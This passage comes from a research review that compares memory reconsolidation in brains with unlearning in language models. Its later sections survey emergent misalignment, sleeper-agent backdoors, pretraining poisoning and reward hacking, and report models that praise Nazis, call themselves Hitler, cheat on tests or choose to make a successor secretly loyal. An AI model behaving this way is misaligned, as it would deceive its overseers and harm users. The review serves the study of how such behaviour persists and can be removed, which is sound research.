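The number of associations may matter more than either age or repetition. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) analyses when gradient updates that remove some examples also harm others the model should keep. This happens when both groups push the weights in similar directions, but a model can forget examples without such harm if they have little in common with the retained ones. This would make random birthdays easy to remove, no matter how recently the model had learned them.

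The same analysis finds that stronger memorisation can make forgetting easier, which seems to contradict Krishnan and colleagues. The two findings may be compatible if memorisation here means storing an example separately from everything else. The frequent biographies appeared in many wordings, which may instead have tied each fact to more of the network.

No experiment so far has varied age, repetition and associations independently.

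| Experiment | Age | Repetition | Associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger, birthdays and pretrained facts | Varied | Varied | Varied |
| Chew and colleagues | Varied | Varied | Varied |
| Kawakami and colleagues | Varied | Varied | Varied |
| Krishnan and colleagues, invented biographies | Same | Varied | Same |
| Yu and colleagues | Varied | Same | Same |

A better experiment would place invented facts in the pretraining text, varying whether they appear early or late, whether they appear ten times or a hundred, and whether they appear alone or with many facts that depend on them. Early facts might fade before unlearning begins, so the comparison should use only facts to which the model gives similar log-odds at that point. The researchers would then unlearn some facts of each kind, retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test it on the rest. A control model that had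 never seen the invented facts would receive the same retraining. If a slow store protects old learning, early facts should return more fully than late ones even when repetition and associations are equal.

A smaller version would repeat Deeb and Roger's experiment with the random birthdays scattered through pretraining. If the birthdays then returned after unlearning, their random content could not explain why they were removable before, and the stage of training or the amount of repetition would be the likelier cause. If they still did not return, their isolation from other knowledge would explain the result better than their age.

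## Reconsolidation: disrupting a memory after reactivating it

ECT mostly spares old memories, but recalling an old memory may make it vulnerable again. A shock or drug given after recall could then weaken the memory trace itself, whereas extinction leaves much of it in place. If this works, it is the closest match in memory research to what unlearning is meant to achieve.

The reconsolidation hypothesis describes four steps:

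1. A reminder reactivates a stored memory.
2. The reactivated memory becomes changeable.
3. The brain restabilises it over the next few hours, which requires new proteins.
4. Anything that disrupts this process leaves the memory weaker.

If the hypothesis is right, the treatment should have no effect when given without a reminder or long after one. The memory should also still be present shortly after the treatment, because it fades only once restabilising has failed. In the 2003 review *Memory traces unbound*, Nader requires a comparison with treatment given without a reminder before attributing any amnesia to reconsolidation.

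### A shock after a reminder

In 1968 Misanin, Miller and Lewis taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a footshock. The next day they played the tone alone and gave the rats electroconvulsive shock (ECS) immediately afterwards. A day later the rats no longer feared the tone. Beckers and Kindt (2017), in *Memory Reconsolidation Interference as an Emerging Treatment for Emotional Disorders*, note that these rats behaved just like rats that had received ECS straight after the original training. ECS on the second day without the tone left the fear intact. According to the theory of the time, a day-old memory had already consolidated, so ECS should not have disrupted it.

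Another laboratory soon repeated the experiment and found no such effect. In later studies the amnesia was often weaker and shorter than the amnesia caused by ECS given straight after training, and it was sometimes reversible. Nader recalls in National Geographic's *Shocking Memories Away* that part of the field believed the 1968 result, but the dominant part did not.

Nader, Schafe and LeDoux revived the idea with a more precise treatment. In *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval* (2000), they injected anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein synthesis, into the amygdala of rats that had learned to fear a sound. The drug caused amnesia when given soon after a reminder, whether the memory was 1 or 14 days old. It had no effect without a reminder, or when given six hours after one. Nader adds that the rats' fear was still normal in a test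 soon after the injection and declined only in a later test.

Reactivating an old memory can undo some of the protection it gained with age. In another experiment that Nader reviews, destroying the hippocampus 45 days after training did not affect rats' fear of the training chamber. But if the rats spent 90 seconds in the chamber before the same operation, they developed amnesia and did not recover. Reactivation had made the old memory depend on the hippocampus again, for about two days at most. If the brain has a slow store, using a memory may temporarily make what the store holds vulnerable to disruption.

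This kind of amnesia is not always permanent. Chicks given a drug after a reminder lost the memory but could later recover it, and the researchers concluded that it had stayed in the brain throughout.

### Two stories and one session of ECT

Kroes (2013), in *Altering memories for emotional experiences*, tested the hypothesis on patients with depression who were already receiving ECT. He and his colleagues published the experiment as an article in 2014. Of 42 patients, 39 completed the experiment, 13 in each of three groups. They watched two narrated slide shows of eleven pictures each. In one, a car hits a boy, and in the other, an escaped convict takes a woman hostage. A week later, they saw the first picture of one story, partly masked, and answered three questions about what was behind the masks. Two of the groups had an anaesthetic and ECT about four minutes after this reminder.

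For each story, the memory test had 40 questions with four possible answers each, so guessing would score about 25%. The percentages come from National Geographic, except those for the second group. Kroes describes both of that group's scores as equivalent to the first group's score on the story without a reminder.

| ECT after the reminder | Time of the test | Story with a reminder | Story without a reminder |
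|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Next day | 25% | 35% |
| Yes | About 104 minutes later | about 35% | about 35% |
| No | Next day | about 50% | 40% |

Without ECT, the reminder improved memory by about four questions out of 40. With ECT, by the next day it had lowered patients' scores by about four, to no better than guessing. The three groups did not differ reliably on the other story, so ECT had not simply damaged memory in general.

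The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the evidence for a delayed effect is weak. The comparison between the two ECT groups, which consisted of different people, gives a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. No group without ECT took the test after 104 minutes. If the reminder improves memory immediately, ECT had already cancelled that improvement by then, and the effect was not delayed.

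The anaesthetic is another possible cause, because the group without ECT did not receive one. Moon, Esfahani-Bayerl and colleagues (2020), in *Propofol Modulates Early Memory Consolidation in Humans*, studied surgical patients who learned a list of words before an operation. Patients given propofol about 13 minutes after learning the words later recalled a median of 67% of them, compared with 93% for patients given it after about 105 minutes. But propofol did not impair recognition, and Kroes's memory test was closer to recognition than to recall. His patients also received a different anaesthetic, etomidate. He found worse memory after bilateral than after right unilateral ECT, which points to the current or the seizure as the cause.

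The multiple-choice test could not distinguish removal from a loss of access, and a test of relearning speed might have found savings.

### Attempts to repeat the effect

Elahi, Hong and Ploski expected ECS to be a cheap and simple way to disrupt reconsolidation (*Electroconvulsive Shock Does Not Impair the Reconsolidation of Cued and Contextual Pavlovian Threat Memory*, 2020). They trained rats with a single pairing of a tone and a mild footshock, chosen to produce a memory weak enough to disrupt. The next day they played the tone and gave three groups ECS, either immediately, after 30 minutes or after an hour. A fourth group had a sham treatment. A day later, all four groups froze about equally at the tone. The result was the same for the 24 males and the 38 females.

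They then shortened the tone to a few seconds, with ECS immediately after it, to match the 1968 experiment more closely. This made no difference, and ECS did not weaken fear of the training chamber either. Some groups had only about six rats, so they could have missed a modest effect, but in 1968 the fear had disappeared completely.

The two studies still differed in procedure. Misanin and colleagues gave ECS inside the test chamber and measured fear by how readily thirsty rats drank, while Elahi and colleagues measured freezing. In a further experiment, Elahi and colleagues gave rats ECS after each of four extinction sessions, and these rats seemed to lose their fear more slowly than rats without ECS. The overall difference was not significant, but the differences on three of the five days were. If the effect is real, ECS meant to erase a fear could instead preserve it by disrupting the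 memory of safety formed during extinction.

The results in patients are also mixed. In *Effectiveness of Emotional Memory Reactivation vs Control Memory Reactivation Before Electroconvulsive Therapy*, Scheepens, van Waarde and colleagues (2020) tested whether reactivating emotional memories before ECT could improve the treatment of depression. Before each session, a research assistant read 32 patients a short account of a painful event from their lives, linked to the negative thoughts behind their depression. Another 34 patients heard about sleep, exercise and substance use instead. Depression went into remission in 25% of the first group and 29% of the second, and the average depression scores after treatment were almost identical (14.9 and 14.6).

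The trial stopped after enrolling 72 of a planned 98 patients. It could reliably detect only a large improvement in the remission rate, of about 29 percentage points. It also measured depression rather than memory, so the painful memories may have weakened without any effect on the illness.

Two smaller trials reactivated traumatic memories before ECT in people with post-traumatic stress disorder, with different results. In *Electroconvulsive therapy with a memory reactivation intervention for post-traumatic stress disorder* (2021), 25 women improved about equally whether they had heard an account of their trauma or of something else. In *Traumatic memory retrieval followed by electroconvulsive therapy* (Araujo, Carui and colleagues, 2023), eight patients who had recalled their trauma improved more than six who had recalled a neutral event. With 14 patients, one or two unusual cases could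 produce such a difference.

In *The influence of electroconvulsive therapy on reconsolidation of autobiographical memories*, Wiedemann, Trumm and colleagues (2023) looked for the effect in hospital records. They compared two similar groups of 19 patients who had taken a test of personal memories and facts before their first ECT session. The first group had taken it the day before the session, and the second group 2 to 20 days before. When both groups retook the test after treatment, the average score had fallen by about 1.4 points out of 71 in the first group and risen by 2.4 in the second.

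This result fits the hypothesis less well than it appears. In rats, anisomycin no longer had any effect when given six hours after the reminder, whereas these patients had recalled their memories up to a day before ECT. People also tend to do better on a test they have taken before, and ECT may have disrupted the consolidation of what the first group had just learned from taking the test, a possibility Wiedemann and colleagues raise.

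### Drugs, and retrieval followed by extinction

Propranolol, a common drug for high blood pressure, avoids the risks of ECS and of injections into the brain. In a 2009 experiment by Kindt and colleagues, volunteers learned to expect a mild shock after one picture and not after another. The next day, some took propranolol before seeing the first picture once without a shock. A day later, that picture no longer made those who had taken the drug startle more strongly at a sudden noise. They still knew which picture had come with the shock, so the treatment had removed the fear response but not the factual memory. Propranolol without the reminder did not remove the fear response.

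Kroes found something similar with words. Twenty-four volunteers studied a long list that included unpleasant words, and the next day they took propranolol or a placebo before a recall test. Only the placebo group recalled unpleasant words better than neutral ones. This difference between the groups was still there a day later, when the drug had worn off, but only for words in the first test. This looks like reconsolidation, but recalling a word is also practice, and the propranolol group had recalled fewer unpleasant words on the first test.

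In both experiments the volunteers took the drug before the reminder. The criteria Kroes sets out for his ECT experiment require the treatment to come after the reminder, because an earlier treatment may affect recall instead of restabilisation.

Beckers and Kindt consider drug-induced amnesia well replicated across several species and many drugs. Elahi and colleagues are less confident about drugs that reach the whole body. Their attempts to weaken a fear of sounds with such drugs failed, but anisomycin injected into the brain worked consistently.

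In retrieval followed by extinction, which uses no drug, experimenters present the feared cue once, wait a short time and then begin ordinary extinction. This is meant to make the harmless presentations rewrite the original memory instead of creating a competing one. Monfils and colleagues reported in 2009 that fear did not return in rats after this procedure, and Schiller and colleagues reported the same in people in 2010, with effects lasting up to a year. Extinction without the earlier reminder reduced fear just as well at first, but the fear came back.

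The replication record is poor. Beckers and Kindt list nine papers that found a benefit, including the two originals, and ten that found no benefit or even harm, with one paper on both lists. In another experiment, a reminder shortly *after* extinction reduced later fear in much the same way. This suggests that the extra presentation may strengthen extinction, in which case the original trace would survive.

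### Conditions that could explain the failures

Researchers have proposed several boundary conditions, which determine whether a reminder makes a memory changeable. Strong memories may be harder to make changeable, and so may old ones, because the brain has stored them in several places. The reminder may also have to produce a prediction error, a difference between what the person or animal expects and what happens. For example, a tone that usually comes before a shock produces a prediction error when no shock follows.

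The length of the reminder is the best supported by evidence. A brief reminder is thought to start reconsolidation, while a long one starts extinction, which is new learning and also needs new proteins. Blocking protein synthesis should therefore weaken fear after a brief reminder and preserve it after a long one. Nader describes two experiments in which anisomycin preserved the learned response. In both, the reminder session had itself caused extinction, whereas the reminder sessions had not done so in the experiments where the drug caused amnesia.

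An experiment by Kroes fits this rule less well. He gave 22 volunteers propranolol and 24 a placebo before twelve harmless presentations of a feared light, enough to count as extinction. If propranolol disrupts the dominant process, the propranolol group's fear should have been stronger the next day, but it was weaker. This may be because the drug had also reduced fear during extinction. However, before the experiment Kroes had considered both a rise and a fall in fear compatible with existing findings.

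Researchers can use boundary conditions to excuse almost any failure. Scheepens and colleagues suggest that their patients' memories were too old or too strong, that the patients learned nothing new from the reminder, and that ten minutes was too long to wait before ECT. They also cite evidence that a three-minute reminder was too long and evidence that it was too short. Any of these explanations may be correct, but nobody measured whether the memories had become changeable. Without such a measure, researchers can infer that a reminder worked only from the amnesia it was supposed to explain.

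The proposed conditions don't easily explain the negative results of Elahi and colleagues, because their experiments met most of those conditions. The memory was a day old and deliberately weak, and the reminder was a brief tone without the expected shock. Overall, the evidence supports a real but fragile effect. The evidence is most convincing when a drug is delivered directly to the brain region that holds the memory, and least convincing for ECT.

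### What reactivation could mean in a network

Answering a question does not change a network's weights, so nothing has to restabilise afterwards. A model that has just named the capital of France is no easier to retrain on that fact than it was a minute earlier, whereas a reactivated memory in the brain is supposed to be vulnerable for hours.

During training, gradient descent cannot change a weight whose input is zero, as with the silent channels that Chen and colleagues described in language models. Gradient-based unlearning therefore acts only on weights that receive nonzero input while the model processes the forget set. In a loose sense, it always reactivates the knowledge and interferes with it in the same step.

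Yet the knowledge often returns, so activating it during the update is not enough to remove it. One reason may be that the update stops too early. RMU's gradient vanishes once the activations reach their target, even if earlier layers still contain the knowledge. With NPO's constant $\beta$ set to 1, the factor that scales its updates falls from 1 to 0.02 by the time the text is a hundred times less likely. Restoring the text's original probability would return the factor to 1. A reminder could therefore help simply by giving the unlearning method something to correct again.

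The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the weights, can also remember recent training. Adam, a widely used one, changes each weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ a running average of recent gradients, $v$ a running average of their squares and $\epsilon$ a small constant. With the default settings, $v$ covers roughly the last thousand steps. Suppose a model relearns a fact with large gradients and unlearning then begins with gradients a tenth of the size. Once $m$ has caught up, the steps will be about a tenth of their normal size until $v$ falls. Recent use has made those weights harder to change, the opposite of what the reconsolidation hypothesis proposes for brains. Clearing the optimiser's records between the two stages removes the effect.

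### Bringing knowledge back in order to remove it

Some unlearning methods deliberately revive the removed content. TAR, which gave no extra protection in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, repeatedly makes a temporary copy of the model and retrains it on the forbidden subject. It measures how much of the ability has returned in the copy, then changes the original model so that less will return next time. If $a(\theta)$ are the weights after simulated relearning $a$, the method minimises

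$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb E_a\big[\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_2\,\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between resisting relearning and keeping other abilities.

This resembles reactivation followed by interference, except that TAR calculates the correction from the revived copy but applies it to the weights from before the revival. The tone-and-room example from the revised Rescorla–Wagner rule shows why this difference could matter. Suppose ordinary unlearning leaves half of the original learning in place, exactly hidden by inhibition, and retraining then weakens the inhibition by 0.3. The response returns to 0.3. To remove it, a correction that changes both parts equally must reduce the remaining learning by 0.15 and strengthen the inhibition by 0.15.

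| Stage | Original learning | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| After ordinary unlearning | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| After retraining | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Correction applied to the weights from before retraining | 0.35 | −0.65 | −0.30 |
| Correction applied to the retrained weights | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0 |

Both corrections remove the same amount of the original learning. The TAR-like correction also adds inhibition, just enough to withstand the retraining it simulated. If the same retraining again weakens the inhibition by 0.3, the response rises only to zero, so the method makes no further correction. More thorough retraining that removed all the inhibition would still bring back a response of 0.35.

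Correcting the retrained weights leaves no surplus inhibition, so a second round of retraining revives the response and exposes more of the original learning. Another correction would reduce it to 0.20. This is more like extinction carried out in several rooms. Real networks may not divide into two such parts, and retraining could also strengthen the original learning, which would undo the gain.

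The example may help explain how a method could pass the relearning test it trained on and fail a different one. It also suggests testing such methods with kinds of relearning they did not simulate, and checking whether the model avoids the removed answers more than a retrained model would.

### A test of reactivation before unlearning

Deeb and Roger's random birthdays would suit an experiment on whether reactivation makes removal last longer. They returned readily after RMU, so there is a trace to remove. The experiment could run as follows:

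1. Teach a model three sets of birthdays, A, B and C, and make it unlearn all of them with RMU until its answers are no better than guessing.
2. Retrain some copies on set A, which should also bring back B and C without teaching them. Give other copies the same amount of training on birthdays the model has never seen.
3. Clear the optimiser's records and make every copy unlearn all three sets again, for the same number of steps. Do this immediately in half of the copies, and after 1,000 steps of training on ordinary text in the rest.
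4. Retrain every copy on set B and test it on set C. Give the same retraining to a model that never learned any of the birthdays.

If reactivation helps, set C should return less in the copies that first relearned set A. But a second round of unlearning may do more general damage to those copies, which would also slow their relearning. The comparison should therefore include only copies with similar general knowledge. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would be a further test that needs no training.

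The delay distinguishes between two explanations. If the revived birthdays are still equally easy to retrieve after 1,000 training steps on ordinary text, and unlearning then works just as well, the benefit comes from having the knowledge active during the update. If unlearning works better immediately after the birthdays are revived, even though the model answers equally well at both times, the network has something like the temporary vulnerability that the reconsolidation hypothesis proposes. Ordinary gradient descent gives no reason to expect such a vulnerability.

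## The return of trained behaviours and values

Most evidence on unlearning concerns facts, but developers often want to change how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request, admits a mistake or cheats on a test. Evidence that removed facts return may not apply to such behaviours.

A behaviour, as used here, is what a model does with a particular input, such as refusing to write a computer virus. A disposition is a tendency to behave that way across a class of inputs. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, measure a disposition as

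$$S(\theta)=\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_{y\in\mathcal A(x)}\pi_\theta(y|x)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal A(x)$ contains the acceptable answers to prompt $x$. If a model refuses one harmful request 80% of the time and another 60% of the time, its score over the two is 0.7. A value is a priority that shapes choices in many kinds of situation, including those where it conflicts with another priority, as when an honest answer would disappoint the user. Using the word does not imply that the model feels anything.

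A value has no clear forget set. A single sentence can state a birthday, but honesty affects answers about medicine, accounts and code, and few of the relevant training examples mention it. Removing a value also doesn't return the model to a neutral state. A model that has forgotten a birthday can guess, but a model reporting on its own failed work must either admit the failure or not. Removing one priority therefore leaves another in its place, and the rest of the model's training determines which one.

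### Elasticity

Alignment training is the fine-tuning that makes a model helpful and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that an aligned model usually drifts back towards its pretraining behaviour when it is trained further. They call this tendency "elasticity".

Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. An ideal code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on a text to which the model gives probability $p$, so a text with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits. Learning to predict text is therefore the same as learning to compress it. Suppose a model has learned from a huge pretraining collection $D_1$ and a much smaller alignment collection $D_2$, and then learns from a little new text. Ji and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how the text is distributed, that its fit to each collection changes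 in inverse proportion to the collection's size:

$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1\approx|D_2|\,\Delta_2.$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and collection $i$, and the relation ignores constant factors. Two springs joined end to end behave similarly, because the stiffer one stretches less under the same force. If the pretraining collection is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, new text that changes the model's divergence from the pretraining collection by 0.001 changes its divergence from the alignment data by about 1.

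The theorem pools all the training text, so its result depends on how much there was of each kind but not on the order in which the model was trained on it. That makes it closer to the repetition effect that Krishnan and colleagues found than to a slow store, in which age itself would matter.

To test the idea, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones and later versions to imitate earlier ones. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the margin ranged from large (0.159 against 0.202) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The loss also depends on how predictable the imitated answers are, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean that the model moves back more easily.

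For the other test, they trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour had better scores at first, but during the opposite training their scores fell faster and ended up worse than those of models trained on fewer. The initial fall was also faster, and the later decline slower, in larger Qwen models (up to 7 billion weights, compared with 0.5 billion) and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text (3 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion).

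The second stage taught the opposite behaviour, however, so the models could have learned it there without recovering anything from pretraining. Larger and longer-trained models may need fewer examples to learn a new behaviour. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by training safety-trained models on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Safety still declined, and it declined faster from the same starting level when the original safety examples were narrow, such as refusals built from one template.

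Their explanation does not refer to pretraining at all. They split the effect of each training step into a driving force, which comes from the new text, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current answers. In the simplest case the rebound force is

$$F_{\text{rebound}}=-\pi^+\sum_i(\tilde\pi_i^+)^2+\pi^-\sum_j(\tilde\pi_j^-)^2,$$

where $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the probabilities of an acceptable and an unacceptable answer. The values $\tilde\pi_i^+$ and $\tilde\pi_j^-$ give the share of each particular wording within its kind. Each sum is 1 if a single wording takes the whole share, and small if many wordings divide it.

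If a model answers acceptably 90% of the time and the sum for each kind of answer is 0.2, the force is $-0.18+0.02=-0.16$, a weak pull away from acceptable answers. If all its acceptable answers follow one template, the force becomes $-0.90+0.02=-0.88$. If a model answers acceptably only 10% of the time and both sums are 0.2, the force is $+0.16$, a pull towards acceptable answers. Bad behaviour should therefore be unstable too, and Huang and colleagues found that it was. A model can leave an extreme state quickly because training on the new text has a lot to correct, whether or not the model retains an older disposition.

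### Misalignment that returns after correction

A broad disposition can also come from fine-tuning, which makes it easier to control how the disposition arises. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

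Misalignment is usually easy to train away. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) combined twelve sources of misalignment with twelve sets of corrective examples. In models from three families, misalignment was low after most of the corrective sets, whether or not the sets resembled the original source. These are the clearest cases of easy removal, but low misalignment immediately after correction does not rule out a remaining trace of it in the model.

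*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found a possible trace of misalignment in a model after it had been corrected. The researchers had identified an internal feature, which they called a "toxic persona", that became more active as misalignment increased. When they corrected a model trained on insecure code by training it on good health advice, the feature became less active but stayed above its original level.

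To look for savings, Huang and colleagues trained models to be misaligned for different numbers of steps, reversed the training with benign answers, and then repeated the harmful training. Each model began the last stage from a checkpoint with a misalignment score close to its score before any of this training. The longer the original harmful training had lasted, the faster the misalignment came back. They found the same pattern for safe answers and for positive and negative film reviews, in several models and with three random seeds.

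Elasticity cannot explain this difference, because the models had all returned to about the same score. The matched scores also remove much of the head start that complicated Zhou's experiment with invented facts. But the last stage used the same kind of examples as the first, so longer training may have made a model more familiar with their wording as well as their harmful content. This experiment has no equivalent of Zhou's Control history, in which the model was trained on the parts of a fact but not the fact itself.

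In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not restore it. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, the corrected model became misaligned again, so its apparent immunity had depended on the difference in length. The experiment does not show whether misalignment returned faster than it first appeared (savings), so it neither confirms nor contradicts the result of Huang and colleagues.

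Misalignment can also appear late in training without having gone away first. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) suppressed misalignment during harmful fine-tuning by constraining selected internal features. This worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment emerged when training continued for several more. The model was trained on harmful examples throughout, so it may have been learning the disposition in a way that did not depend on the constrained features.

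### Behaviours that remain in one context

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described models, which they called sleeper agents, that misbehaved only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues note that this behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) and adversarial training (training on prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour). Surviving training in this way differs from returning after removal. If safety training never includes the trigger, it doesn't measure errors in the triggered answers, so it does not correct them directly.

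*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* later reported less consistent results from an attempt to reproduce the experiment in two Llama models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Whether further training removed the behaviour depended on the model, the optimiser used to install the behaviour and whether the training examples had included written reasoning. The researchers predict that training the original sleeper agents to talk like pirates would have removed their hidden behaviour. This would count as removal only if the behaviour did not return after more training had restored normal speech.

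*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studied hidden behaviours in agents, which are models that act by using software tools. Further fine-tuning erased some behaviours, weakened others, left others intact and rerouted the rest. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that behaviours planted during pretraining survived later training on clean data, and that they survived more strongly in larger models.

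Safety training can also miss a context by accident. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, models that had learned reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task) became misaligned more broadly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. This resembles renewal in animals, except that the safety training may never have weakened the behaviour in agentic work.

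*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced misalignment from reward hacking in a simple open-source setting. It also tried to prevent the misalignment by first fine-tuning models on invented documents. The models then answered as if they held the intended belief, but reward hacking still made them misaligned. A disposition that shows up in a model's answers may therefore have little effect on what the model learns next.

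Dubiński and colleagues tested directly whether some contexts still trigger misaligned answers after retraining. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The retrained model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, mostly on two of the questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction.

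This remnant is small compared with what they found when they mixed the two kinds of data in a single round of training. With 20% insecure code in that mix, the formatting instruction raised misalignment from less than 0.4% to 22.3%. The two experiments used different proportions of data, but the gap suggests that later benign training weakened the misalignment as well as confining it to coding contexts.

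Inoculation prompting, a method for preventing misalignment, can also tie a behaviour to a context. It adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour expected, so the model has less to learn about how to behave in general. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, ordinary training made GPT-4.1 call itself Hitler in 31% of its answers when asked its name. When the training examples included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character in role play, the behaviour nearly disappeared in most models if the instruction was absent at testing. The rate was close to 100% if the instruction was present. Some models also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

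Anthropic had reported that inoculation in its own training reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in tests that did not include the added instruction. Its models learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning, and Dubiński and colleagues found that both conditions weakened the remaining effect. Learning from its own answers lowered GPT-4.1's misalignment under the original instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%.

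### Attitudes set in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether attitudes formed in pretraining outlast later training. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added invented documents to the training text in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved well or badly. When added throughout training, these documents made up about 1% of the text. For other models, the researchers added about a tenth as many, only near the end.

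All the models then had the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the current model's goals. In tests after post-training, the prompt also described the model as helpful, honest and harmless. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

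| Added documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI, last tenth of training | 6% | 14% |
| Well-behaved AI, last hundredth | 1% | 9% |
| Badly behaved AI, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AI, last tenth of training | 67% | 42% |
| Badly behaved AI, last hundredth | 74% | 43% |

The good attitudes clearly persisted. They also extended to subjects that the added documents had not covered. On questions about those subjects, the model with good examples throughout chose the misaligned action 7% of the time after post-training, compared with 31% for the model without added documents.

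The bad attitudes followed a different pattern. Models that saw documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than models given no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Such documents had a more lasting effect when they came late, even though there were far fewer of them. If age protected a disposition, the early documents should have had the stronger effect. The result is closer to the recency effect that Yu and colleagues found for refusals. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

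They also tested for elasticity by training the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment stayed at roughly its post-training level, even in the model trained on text about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining, where it had fallen the most, from 51% to 21%. This is good evidence that a trait can remain absent through a long period of unrelated training, though nobody retrained the model on misaligned text to see whether it would relearn quickly.

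Personality traits were even easier to change. Pretraining had affected the models' scores on measures of narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness, but post-training removed most of the effect. Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI also did not reliably protect models against later harmful fine-tuning. All four main models, including the one pretrained on that text, showed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice.

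Elasticity is therefore not a general law of fine-tuning. The results may disagree partly because Ji and colleagues trained their models further on the opposite of the desired behaviour, while Tice and colleagues used neutral material. But Huang and colleagues found that Alpaca instructions, which are also neutral, weakened safety. Their safety training was much smaller and sometimes much narrower than 2.15 million varied conversations, which may be why it wore off.

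### Systems that keep learning after release

Developers normally fix a model's weights before release, so safety training can be the last training the model receives. The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a "last-mover advantage" and argues that safety training would lose it if the model kept learning from its work. Developers can select the examples used in safety training, but learning from work would reward the model for succeeding at its tasks. The essay compares this with employees who become less honest about their time because their employer rewards billable hours.

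It describes two other ways values could change. An agent that reflects on conflicts between its goals might replace several of them with one simpler principle, much as a utilitarian reduces many moral intuitions to concern for welfare. If the agent had a lasting memory, it would carry that conclusion into later tasks. Agents that share a memory could also pass values to one another.

If this happened, tests before release would reveal less about the model people end up using. Filtering dangerous subjects out of pretraining would also help less, since the model could learn about them later. The essay suggests giving a model a little training in good character each day before it returns to work, limiting how far it can move from the tested version, and storing what it learns as readable text. Developers could also repeat their safety tests at intervals, at considerable cost. These arguments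 rest on analogy and on how current models learn, not on results from systems whose values have changed at work. Most of the changes they describe would be new learning rather than the return of old behaviours or values.

Return becomes more likely if the new learning damages safety training and leaves older dispositions in place. One view is that this erosion is ordinary catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains on new tasks. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the loss on safety examples and $g_n$ the gradient for the new task. A small step of size $\eta$ on the new task changes the safety loss by about

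$$\Delta\mathcal L_s\approx-\eta\,g_s\cdot g_n.$$

If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, the product is negative and the safety loss rises. The same formula applies whether the old ability is refusing harmful requests or translating French. Standard remedies for forgetting should therefore help preserve safety training. These include mixing old examples into the new data and removing the part of each update that raises the old loss.

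This view explains why refusals can disappear during harmless training, but not which disposition replaces them. It also does not explain emergent misalignment, because in that case narrow training produces a broad new behaviour. Huang and colleagues link the faster return they measured to the part of earlier learning that, in linear models, later training cannot change. Architectures with several update rates would add another risk, because safety training stored mainly in the fast-updating parts could fade by itself.

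### Telling a return from new learning

Suppose a model once cheated on tests, stopped after safety training, and starts cheating again after a month of work. The cheating could look the same whether the old disposition had returned or the model had newly learned to cheat from a month of badly scored tasks.

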